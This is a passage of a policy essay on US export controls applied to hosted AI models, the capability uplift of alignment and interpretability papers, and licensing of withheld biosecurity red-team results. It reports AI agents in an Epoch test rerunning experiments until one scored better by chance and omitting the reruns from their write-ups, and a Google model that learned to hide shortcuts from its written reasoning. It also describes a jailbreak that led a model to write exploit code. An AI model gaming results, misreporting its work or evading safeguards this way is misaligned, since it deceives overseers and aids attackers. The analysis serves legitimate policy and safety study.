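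The order included deemed exports, so it applied to foreigners inside the United States. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* says this included Anthropic employees who were neither citizens nor permanent residents. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lost access while evaluating them.

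Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, 15 CFR 744.22, lets BIS require a licence where it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users, or serve military intelligence purposes, in certain countries. The second, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. It is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute that authorises the EAR.

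The first provision fits the order poorly. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, points out that 744.22 concerns a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, while Lutnick's order applied to the nationals of every country. The order therefore covered a Canadian lawyer drafting a contract with Fable 5 as well as a Russian intelligence officer. Lutnick also did not say what military intelligence use the models would serve.

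Four members of Congress, two from each party, questioned the second provision on 18 June in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had completed the interagency and public notice process that the statute requires before the government identifies an emerging technology, and if not, what entitled it to skip that step. They also asked whether other companies' models had the same capability and whether their developers would receive similar letters.

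Commerce had not yet formally withdrawn list entry 4E091, which might have covered the weights, but it had told its officials not to enforce it. The entry also applied to model weights, not to conversations with a model running on Anthropic's computers.

### What set off the letter

The government acted on a private report from researchers at Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. When they used it, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

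David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, publicly gave the government's side. By his account, as Rozenshtein recounts it, a partner that both sides trusted had demonstrated the jailbreak, and Anthropic refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks described the export control as a reluctant last resort. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official told Fox Business the company's "recklessness" had damaged the government's trust.

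Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and added little to what attackers could already do. In its tests, many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could also produce the exploit demonstration, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot and Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

If the company's own tests are right, this jailbreak gave almost no misuse uplift. That does not fully resolve the government's concern, because Fable 5 ran on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic called better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. An official who learned that the safeguards had been bypassed might reasonably have worried about what the next jailbreak would release. That would be a reason to test the safeguards quickly, but it does not explain why British evaluators and Anthropic's own foreign researchers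 also had to lose access.

### The lifting of the controls and the lawsuit

Commerce relaxed the order in two steps. The first came on 26 June, when Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to its own foreign employees and to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his finding that suitable safeguards were in place and his warning that he could change the list "at any time". The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed as they were.

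On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable had "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. The company promised to give the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and to provide staff to help test them.

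The letter therefore got results faster than rulemaking could have. But the cited provisions did not specify how good Anthropic's safeguards had to be before Commerce would lift the order. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, attributed the 18-day shutdown to the lack of a standard process for judging the risks of advanced models and the lack of proportionate remedies.

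One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government on 23 June in the federal court in Washington (*Legion Legaltech, Corp. v. United States*, No. 1:26-cv-02225). The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. It is American, but some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. It told the court that losing the models had done it "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. It asked a judge to set the order aside and said it would also seek an injunction.

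Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). It also argued that the model and its outputs are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion filed, so there was little left for an injunction to stop.

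### Is using a hosted model an export?

When somebody in Toronto sends a prompt to Fable 5, the weights stay on a server and only the text of the reply goes to Canada. Commerce's authority to cut off ordinary users depended on whether Anthropic had exported anything.

Commerce has a serious case. Export controls have covered software and know-how as well as goods for decades. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, a commentary by the export lawyer Loveless, makes the government's argument that an advanced AI model is the kind of dual-use capability these controls exist to govern. The deemed export rule can already treat a conversation in California as an export, because what matters is what a foreign person gains, whether or not anything crosses a border. A foreign person who can use a model whenever she likes has gained most of its value.

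She may also be able to copy part of it through distillation, which means sending the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories do this to its models. On this view, a model's abilities can be copied even if its weights never leave the server. Reddie (2026) observes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that officials increasingly treat access to advanced AI as a strategically significant transfer in its own right.

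The text of the regulations favours the other side. The deemed export rule requires a "release" of technology or source code, and users of Fable 5 do not see its weights, architecture or code. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release if the technology is not revealed, and BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* adds that the rules were built around separate transfers of an identifiable item from one party to another, whereas a hosted model is a service that people use continuously.

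The essay answers the distillation argument by comparing models to ordinary software. With effort, an engineer can recover something like a program's source code, which humans write and read, from its object code, which a computer runs. The deemed export rule still excludes object code, so something does not count as a release merely because information could be laboriously extracted from it.

The comparison is weaker if distillation has become routine, as Anthropic's warnings suggest. Even then, distillation would be a better reason to restrict customers who send millions of systematic queries, or customers in particular countries, than to cut off every foreigner. And the report that prompted the order was about a jailbreak, not copying the model.

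The House of Representatives and BIS have both acted as though remote access needs rules of its own. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Rozenshtein reads this as a sign that existing law does not clearly cover such use. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove a doubt. The November 2026 rule also supports this reading, because it restricts remote computing by requiring licences for the chips, and so doesn't need to treat each use of a rented machine as an export.

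The Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, and Commerce might have tried to borrow from them, but they rest on a different statute with its own definitions and protection for informational materials. Another theory is that a model's reply is controlled technology when it contains what someone needs to build a listed item. That could cover a reply about a cyberattack tool, but it would hardly cover every reply to a foreigner.

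According to the essay, Anthropic had a possible defence in section 734.7, the rule on published information. That defence seems doubtful for a hosted model, because although anyone could pay to use Fable 5, people outside the company could not download it and pass it on.

The better reading of the present rules is that answering a prompt does not export the model. But Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay both conclude that giving a foreign employee direct access to the weights probably is a release of technology. The legal basis for the order was therefore strongest for Anthropic's foreign researchers, the smallest group it affected. Even for them, Commerce would have had to explain how a French or Indian researcher was connected to military intelligence.

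### What a letter could mean for unpublished research

Lutnick's letter named two models, but BIS could write a similar letter about a method, because the EAR treat both technology and software as items. These letters are private, so outsiders might not hear of it.

Suppose a company has developed an unpublished way of training models to find flaws in software. The method is EAR99, so the company's engineers discuss it with French and Indian colleagues without a licence. BIS then informs the company that it needs a licence to release the method to any foreign person. The French and Indian engineers have to leave the project until the company gets a licence, even though neither the method nor the control list has changed.

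The Entity List does not restrict results that a university group is free to publish and intends to publish. By the same reasoning, a letter that requires a licence for an item should not apply to such a group's results, even if its method is the same as the company's. The company could have had this protection too if it had cleared the paper for publication before the letter came.

Until then, nobody at the company had much reason to care whether the method qualified for the exclusion. Afterwards, the French engineer's access to a meeting may depend on whether a manager had signed a publication form. Companies that publish a lot of safety research might therefore benefit from deciding early what they will release and keeping a dated record of the decision.

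The company could also still publish the method after the letter arrives, if BIS keeps to its position that the EAR do not restrict publication. (Whether the government could stop the publication by other means is a constitutional question.)

The exclusion would not have helped outside researchers who needed the models themselves, because it does not cover research inputs such as a model. After 12 June, a foreign doctoral student studying how Fable 5 handles deceptive requests could still share her existing findings with anyone, but she could not run another experiment on the model, even if she intended to publish every finding.

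Restricting foreign employees' access is a particular problem for alignment and security work. Rozenshtein warned that a control on weights could bar some of the researchers a company needs to fix the weakness that worries the government. Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign employees two weeks after the order, but only for Mythos 5. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls based on users' nationality. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) preferred vetting staff by the risk they pose, so that American laboratories could keep recruiting from abroad.

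### What remains within reach once weights are public

An "is informed" letter would be of little use against a model whose weights are already on a public website. Published weights are not subject to the EAR, so the licence requirement would not apply to them. Even if it did, the developer could not recall the copies. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls can then work only at particular chokepoints.

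Computing power is the clearest of these. The largest models need many advanced chips to run, and more to retrain, and the November 2026 rule applies to chips whether the model on them is secret or public. A Chinese company can download an American model for free but may still be unable to rent enough American chips to serve it to millions of customers. The rule restricts the use of a small model much less, because it can run on an ordinary computer.

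Anything the developer has kept back also remains subject to the EAR. This might include the training code, the data, a stronger version of the model still in testing, or the engineers' unwritten knowledge of why earlier training runs failed. Most of it would be EAR99, but BIS could require a licence for any part of it by letter.

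## How much capability do interpretability and training-method papers pass on?

Once a method is on a public website, the EAR no longer restrict who may learn it. What that costs depends on how much readers gain. The record for general uplift is uneven. One alignment method changed how the large developers train their products. The best-documented interpretability finding to feed into a new architecture contributed to much smaller savings, and other ideas did most of the work. (Red-teaming papers raise the separate problem of misuse uplift.)

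### Training from human feedback

Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. The resulting model continues documents well but often doesn't do what a user wants. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) treated this as an alignment problem and tried to make OpenAI's GPT-3 follow its users' intentions.

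Contractors wrote good responses to a set of prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's responses to each prompt, and the team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings. Finally, GPT-3 produced new responses, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted GPT-3's weights to raise the scores. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

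The team tuned models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (weights). Evaluators preferred the smallest tuned model's answers to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. They preferred the largest tuned model's answers to the original's 85% of the time. By the paper's figures, tuning the largest model took less than 2% of the computing that OpenAI had spent on pretraining GPT-3.

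These comparisons measure how much people liked the answers to the kinds of prompt OpenAI's customers sent. They do not show that the small model had as much knowledge as the large one. When the original GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples, evaluators preferred the tuned model only 71% of the time, so a skilled user could get part of the benefit by prompting well. Tuning also lowered some scores on standard language tests, and the team mixed pretraining data back in to limit the drop.

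A company selling a product, though, cares mostly about how useful it is to ordinary people. OpenAI made the tuned models the default for its customers in January 2022 and trained ChatGPT by nearly the same method later that year. Other developers followed, and some form of training on preferences became standard.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF as a safety researcher, defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that avoiding it would at best have led people to underestimate AI systems for longer, and that change would have been faster and more abrupt once they realized what the systems could do. He may well be right, but his argument implies that the research sped up AI progress in the short run.

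*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, gives a cleaner measurement of the capability gained from an alignment method. The team trained one reward model to grade every step of a mathematical solution and another to grade solutions only by their final answer. They favoured the first approach partly on safety grounds, because it rewards reasoning that people have endorsed. When each reward model had to pick the best of many attempts at competition problems, the step-by-step grader chose a correct solution 78% of the time and the other 72%. Safety measures often reduce performance, which researchers call an alignment tax. Here the method improved performance (a negative alignment tax), and this was part of the case for publishing, because the team hoped it would encourage other developers to adopt the method.

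### Which safety benchmarks track capability

RLHF could be an exception, or much of what is called safety research could be capability research. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested the second possibility on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to report progress. The title refers to presenting capability gains as safety progress.

They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. They put the standardised scores in a matrix *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and calculated its first principal component, *PC*₁. This is the weighting of the benchmarks that most separates the models. A model's capability score is its entry in *B* · *PC*₁, which captured about 71% of the variation among the models.

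The team then ranked the same models on each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer, and compared each ranking with their ranking by capability score. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long passages (used to study the oversight of advanced AI) | 88.8% |
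| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives the kind of answers people prefer in conversation | 78.7% |
| GCG | It resists automatically generated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | It avoids harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
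| WMDP (biosecurity) | It lacks knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so TruthfulQA and ETHICS were at least as closely related to general capability as a typical capability benchmark. Resistance to jailbreaks did not follow this pattern, and more capable models were more sycophantic.

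Even within one subject, metrics can differ widely in how closely they track capability. A calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, adds the calibration error to a second term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Across language models, it had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 20.1%. A developer could therefore improve its Brier score just by training a larger model.

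The study is good evidence against taking a safety score at face value, but it measures uplift only indirectly. A high correlation means that more capable models tend to score higher, which doesn't imply that a technique for raising the score makes a model better at anything else. All the chat models had already had some tuning, so the results provide little evidence about what that tuning added. Ren and colleagues left out interpretability because it had no well-established benchmarks.

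No one seems to have done a comparable study of individual safety papers since. Later researchers have measured the capability gains from training methods more directly, though mostly for methods with no safety purpose. For interpretability, the best evidence is still the history of particular findings.

### From induction heads to new architectures

The clearest example begins with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic. They studied transformers, the architecture behind most language models, which use a mechanism called attention to draw information from any earlier word in a text. The team gave the name "induction heads" to parts of this mechanism that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the same word will follow it again. If "Mrs Dursley" appears once in a text, an induction head makes "Dursley" more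 likely after the next "Mrs". The team argued that these heads account for much of a model's ability to learn from its prompt.

Other researchers wanted to replace attention because the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. State-space models, which carry a running summary forward instead of processing every earlier word again, needed less computation but were worse at language. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), by Fu, Dao and colleagues, used the induction task as one of two small tests to find out why. Earlier state-space models failed most of the induction tests. The team designed a new layer, H3, that could store a word and compare it with later ones, and it passed. A language model built from H3 layers performed nearly as well as a transformer of the same size, and a version that kept two attention layers did slightly better than the transformer.

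Poli and colleagues extended the approach in *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023), again using tests that drew on interpretability work. Their architecture matched a transformer's quality with 20% less training compute on passages of about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Gu and Dao built on the H3 design in Mamba (2023), which developers have combined with attention in commercial models such as AI21's Jamba.

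Anthropic's finding clearly influenced this line of research, but how much it contributed is harder to judge. It supplied a test that took little compute and detected a weakness that mattered in full-sized models. The state-space layers came from signal processing and earlier work on long sequences, and the multiplications that let H3 compare words came from research on forms of attention that need less compute. The second of the two tests, recalling a value paired with a given key, was several years older than the induction heads paper and exposed a similar weakness. These researchers would probably have found a similar design anyway, perhaps later and after more failed attempts. The 20% saving is best treated as a generous upper limit on what interpretability contributed to Hyena.

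In another case the finding led almost directly to the method. Xiao and colleagues, in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), found that trained models direct a lot of attention to the first few tokens of a text, whatever those tokens mean. If a program deletes them to save memory during a long conversation, the output degrades sharply. Keeping four of them let models run stably over millions of tokens. OpenAI later gave its gpt-oss models a learned component that does a similar job. The case shows that knowledge of a model's internals can be valuable, but it isn't evidence that safety research passes on capability, because the researchers were trying to make models more efficient.

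Interpretability research can also produce training methods that mostly improve safety. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues identified patterns of internal activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. Adding a trait's pattern to a model's internal activity during training made the model less likely to acquire that trait from bad data, with little effect on a general knowledge test. A competitor who adopted the method would get a better-behaved model with little gain in capability.

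### The dispute over publishing interpretability

Interpretability researchers were arguing about this before most of these examples appeared. In April 2023 Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that he still supported interpretability research but did not think all of it should stay public indefinitely. If researchers came to understand AI systems well enough to advance frontier capabilities, he wanted them to keep that work private.

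Later that month, in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan concluded that the question has no general answer. They said an author should compare how readily a result would advance alignment with how readily it would advance capabilities. They suggested circulating work with high capability potential among a few trusted people first, and publishing the rest widely. Publishing helps a young field because outsiders can check the findings and newcomers can learn from them. But a basic insight into how networks compute can also suggest improvements that its discoverers never considered.

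Charbel-Raphaël Segerie replied more pessimistically that August in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. He doubted that interpretability would deliver most of the safety benefits its supporters expected, and thought the world was too poorly coordinated for researchers to do this work safely in public. If he is right about the benefits, even a small uplift in capabilities is hard to justify. But the same doubt weakens the fear of uplift, because methods that explain large models too poorly to make them safe may also explain them too poorly to improve them much.

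By 2025 many interpretability researchers openly discussed the field's practical uses. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Sharkey and colleagues, lists better training and cheaper operation among the possible applications. These were hopes more than results, but capability uplift is harder to treat as an accidental side effect when researchers advertise it.

Hobbhahn and Chan's test is hard to apply to the induction heads paper. A reviewer in early 2022 would have seen a study of how existing models work, with no proposal for a new one. The reviewer would have had to foresee that a group working on state-space models would turn it into a diagnostic test within the year.

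### What a training method is worth to its readers

Training-method papers are meant to help readers build more capable models, but how much they help depends on the reader's computing power. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3, and estimated how much computing power the original researchers used for each.

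The innovations often took very little computing to develop. About half would have been possible with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, which fit in a single server, or with no more total computing than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. The researchers who invented the transformer worked on one machine with eight older chips. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no computing because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, which could be checked without long training runs.

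Barnett inferred that export controls on chips are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries. He also catalogued 17 innovations for DeepSeek-V3 and found that DeepSeek had developed only five of them itself, which shows how widely developers use methods published by others. DeepSeek's true share may be lower, because companies tend to cite their own work.

His figures cover the experiments that researchers reported. They leave out the failed ones, which could account for most of the computing and which a reader of the finished paper doesn't have to run. They also leave out much of the later work of checking that an idea still helps in a large model. Among innovations that needed significant computing, the amount needed grew about two and a half times a year.

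A method that took few resources to find may still be of little use to someone with few chips. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, express a method's value as a compute-equivalent gain, *f*(*C*). If the old method needs an amount of computing *C* to reach some level of performance, the new one needs *C* / *f*(*C*). A gain of 10 means the new method reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computing. They write the gain as a function because it can change with *C*.

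The team trained small transformers and small LSTMs, the older type of network that transformers replaced, and compared how quickly each improved. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computing than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher level. The team extrapolated to about 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical training budget for a notable model in 2023, and estimated that switching to transformers would make training about 352 times more efficient.

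Most other changes, such as better activation functions and ways of encoding word order, each gave a gain of less than a factor of two, and these gains barely changed with scale. They also overlapped, so the measured total at small scale was a factor of 7.9, while multiplying the separate gains, including the transformer's, predicted 21.7. How much a paper helps its reader therefore depends on what else the reader already uses.

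Over the whole period from 2012 to 2023, the team reconstructed a gain of about 3,360-fold. They attributed 88% of it, on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and a correction to how developers divide computing between a model's size and its training data. Neither change began as safety research. The large figures are extrapolated from models with fewer than 30 million parameters, hundreds of times smaller than a modest chatbot, and small errors in the measured trends could change them a lot. The direction is more certain, because the gap was already widening within the range they tested.

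Scher (2026) writes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that anyone with a server can test a new idea, and that no known method could reliably detect such small clusters around the world. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and finding out which ones will work at scale takes far more computing. A paper from a well-funded company may therefore be more useful for its evidence that a method works at scale than for the method itself. An alignment paper that tests its technique on a frontier model gives competitors the same kind of evidence.

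The Chinese company in the earlier example, which wants to apply a published method in a Malaysian data centre, benefits even with a small cluster if the method's gain is the same at every scale. If most of the gain appears only in large runs, the November 2026 limits on renting chips also restrict how much the company can get out of the paper.

### Rediscovering a method without the paper

One could measure a paper's value more directly by asking capable researchers to solve the same problem without it. The research group Epoch AI has done something close to this with AI agents. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test built around Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

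Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing baseline. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper, and each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the baseline, but its method made training much slower. After Epoch adjusted for the slowdown and excluded out-of-scope gains, the figure was 15%. The full report (Owen, 2026) gives a figure of 2% for Fable 5, so little that the summary counts its technique as a failure.

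Both agents also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, then played down or left out the reruns in their write-ups. Sol's small gain seems to have come from copying older methods it already knew.

On these numbers, at least 85% of the improvement in the human paper was beyond what the agents could find for themselves. Fable 5 still fell short of the published result when Epoch gave it the paper's full text. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly reconstructing SDPO, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several discouraging experiments.

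This weakly supports the Corson panel's belief that a visitor learns more by working on a project than by reading the resulting paper. The agents' failures may reflect their own limits. A human engineer might have persisted where Fable 5.1 gave up, and Epoch did not have human teams attempt the task with and without the paper. The test also covers only one technique, which its inventors had already shown to work.

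The case studies behind *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* point to a different weakness. Agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results. If agents are better at building things than at choosing what to build, a paper that identifies a promising direction is especially useful to them. Each publication will become more useful to whoever runs the agents as they get better at following instructions in papers, and less useful as they get better at finding such ideas on their own.

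### A safety warning from a training run

Some training lessons are hard to classify as safety or capability. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an accident in a Google training run. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. Google had a penalty for shortcuts, such as satisfying a test without doing the task, and mistakenly applied it to the written reasoning.

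The model's open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. It had become less candid, but anyone looking only at its reasoning would have thought the training was working. Google gave the accident as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

A competitor who reads what Google published learns something about how to train a reasoning model and may avoid wasting a training run. The general uplift is small, since leaving the reasoning alone does not make a model better at mathematics or programming. A dishonest developer could also apply the lesson in reverse, to make a model's reasoning look cleaner than its behaviour. But OpenAI researchers had already reported a similar effect in experiments in 2025, so Google gave such a developer little new information.

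The benefit of publishing is larger. Other companies could make the same mistake and not notice it, because the obvious sign of trouble disappears. Google learned the lesson in a training run that few others could afford, but applying it costs almost nothing. This kind of result therefore helps a small laboratory nearly as much as a large one, unlike the transformer, which was more valuable to readers with larger computing clusters.

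### The missing measurements

The most careful estimates leave out the methods closest to alignment. Barnett restricted his list to pretraining, so it excludes RLHF and instruction tuning. Gundlach and colleagues measured how efficiently a model learns to predict text. They point out that instruction tuning and constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles, make models more useful without improving that efficiency. By their measure, the work of Ouyang and colleagues improved efficiency by a factor of about one, which is effectively no gain, even though people preferred its smallest model to one 100 times the size.

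Private use of published findings is also invisible. Academics cite their sources, so the architecture papers name the interpretability research they drew on. A company that used a published finding to improve a secret model would have no reason to announce it, and its competitors might never learn why the model improved. The known cases are therefore a minimum, and nobody knows how many others there are.

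Even in a known case, it is unclear when someone else would have made the discovery. Publishing RLHF brought it forward by only a month if other laboratories were a month from finding it, but by much more if they were three years away. To help estimate such effects, an evaluator could adapt Epoch's design by giving a safety paper to some capable agents, withholding it from others, and comparing the general performance of the models each group trained. Agents are not yet reliable enough for the results to tell us much about human readers, but the experiment would test safety papers, which Epoch's SDPO trial did not.

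Weighing uplift against safety is harder, because the two have no common unit. Computing saved is easy to express as a ratio, but no similar figure exists for the harm a developer avoids by reading about Google's accident. Someone who knew that an alignment paper would make training 5% cheaper would still have to judge whether its contribution to safety outweighed that uplift.

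## What happens to safety tests whose results are too dangerous to publish?

The fundamental research exclusion gives a careless red team more freedom than a careful one, because withholding a finding brings it under the EAR. Suppose a team finds that a model will explain how to produce a dangerous toxin. If the team is free to publish everything and intends to, it can discuss the finding with colleagues from any country. If it keeps the dangerous part secret, it has to check whether it needs a licence to share that part with each of them.

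Withholding a result matters little for most AI findings, because the withheld material is usually EAR99. But BIS has long listed dangerous pathogens and toxins, along with the technology for producing them, so a team that withholds results from a biological weapons test may need a licence before a foreign member can read them. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, argue that rules meant to stop the spread of biological weapons may for this reason be making such weapons more likely.

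### What evaluators produce

AI companies test whether their models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues describe Anthropic's biological tests, in which evaluators ask the model short questions, discuss weapon design with it at length and give it multistep tasks to complete on its own. Evaluators also ask it to engineer harmless organisms, to judge how inventive it might be with harmful ones.

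*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) divides such testing into three methods. Automated tests are repeatable and broad, but they do not capture the back-and-forth of real misuse. In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker. Human uplift trials measure how much a model helps people, usually by comparing participants with and without access to it. The results of the last two methods depend partly on who takes part, so a company that admits only Americans could end up with different results and a smaller team.

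These tests produce prompts, transcripts, reports and notes on how testers got past the safeguards. An expert's comments on a transcript may be more sensitive than the transcript itself, because they show which parts would work and which are the model's mistakes.

Few organisations can do these tests. According to *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025), Amazon uses Deloitte to test its models for biological risks and works with Nemesys Insights, which runs uplift studies and red-teaming exercises. Bloomfield and colleagues write that the small community of evaluators frequently includes foreigners with critical expertise. They cite a paper in *Science*, by researchers in the United States, Switzerland and Britain, that exposed weaknesses in the screening of DNA orders and helped to fix them.

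### When a foreign colleague needs a licence

Much of a test record contains no controlled technology. Scores and refusals contain no instructions for producing a pathogen, and a reply that only repeats a public textbook contains published information. But a model can combine scattered public facts into instructions that no source contains, and evaluators are testing for this ability. If someone would need those instructions to produce a listed pathogen or toxin, the transcript contains technology that has its own entry on the control list.

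Showing the transcript to a British colleague in San Francisco is then a deemed export to Britain, unless she has a green card. Whether the company needs a licence depends on what the transcript is about. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Allied Governments Favorable Treatment* (2023) removed the licence requirement for most listed pathogens and toxins, and the related technology, when exported to members of the Australia Group. The group's 43 members, including Britain and Canada, coordinate their controls on chemical and biological materials. In 2021, BIS approved about 1,000 applications for exports to these members and denied none.

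The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept the licence requirement for two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin (BIS, *Implementation of Certain Australia Group Decisions*, 2024). For these, companies need a licence for every destination, "including Australia, Canada, and the United Kingdom" (BIS, *Proliferation of chemical and biological weapons*). An American evaluator therefore needs a licence to show a Canadian colleague a withheld transcript about producing ricin, but doesn't need one for a transcript about producing Nipah virus.

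The State Department's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2016) revised the ITAR munitions list's separate category for chemical and biological agents. The category includes biological agents with certain genetic modifications that would make them more effective as weapons. Almost any release of the related technical data to a foreign person needs the State Department's authorisation. The ITAR exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia don't cover controlled information about biological agents. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, even an informal conversation with a foreign colleague about how a model could help weaponise anthrax could be an export that needs authorisation.

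The table below shows roughly how the rules apply to withheld results. It assumes that the colleagues work in the United States on temporary visas and that no special restriction, such as an Entity List entry, applies.

| Withheld material | British or Canadian colleague | Chinese colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and refusal rates | No licence | Usually no licence |
| A general jailbreak prompt | No licence | Usually no licence |
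| How to produce most listed pathogens | No licence | Licence from BIS |
| How to produce ricin or saxitoxin | Licence from BIS | Licence from BIS |
| How to make an agent on the munitions list | State Department authorisation | State Department authorisation |

A licence can take a month or more, while companies try to finish their evaluations in weeks. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that a company must delay its model, restrict the tests to US citizens or risk breaking the law. They note that both agencies can grant authorisations for several years, which let a company repeatedly share specified information with named foreigners. Such an authorisation should remove most of the delay for a permanent team. It helps less with a specialist brought in at short notice, or with a finding the company did not foresee when it applied.

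How often this happens is unclear. Neither Bloomfield and colleagues' article nor OpenAI's complaint to the White House, described below, names a test that licensing delayed or stopped. The legal problem is real, but its practical effect may vary a lot with a company's staff and the subjects it tests.

### Who exports a model's answer?

Answering a prompt probably does not export the model, but the answer may be an export. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that an answer can be controlled technology because the EAR and the ITAR define what they control by its content, whether a person or a machine wrote it. This part of the argument is convincing, since instructions for producing a toxin are as useful to a reader from a model as from a chemist.

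The Law Reform Institute, where Khawam and Schnabel work, tested this with an expert who had analysed ITAR classifications for the State Department. They asked models from four leading American developers straightforward questions about several categories of military items, without using jailbreaks. Every model produced information that would likely count as ITAR technical data in at least one category. Nobody checked the replies by building anything from them, so the test did not establish that they were accurate. Accuracy could also matter legally, because wrong instructions are not required to produce an item.

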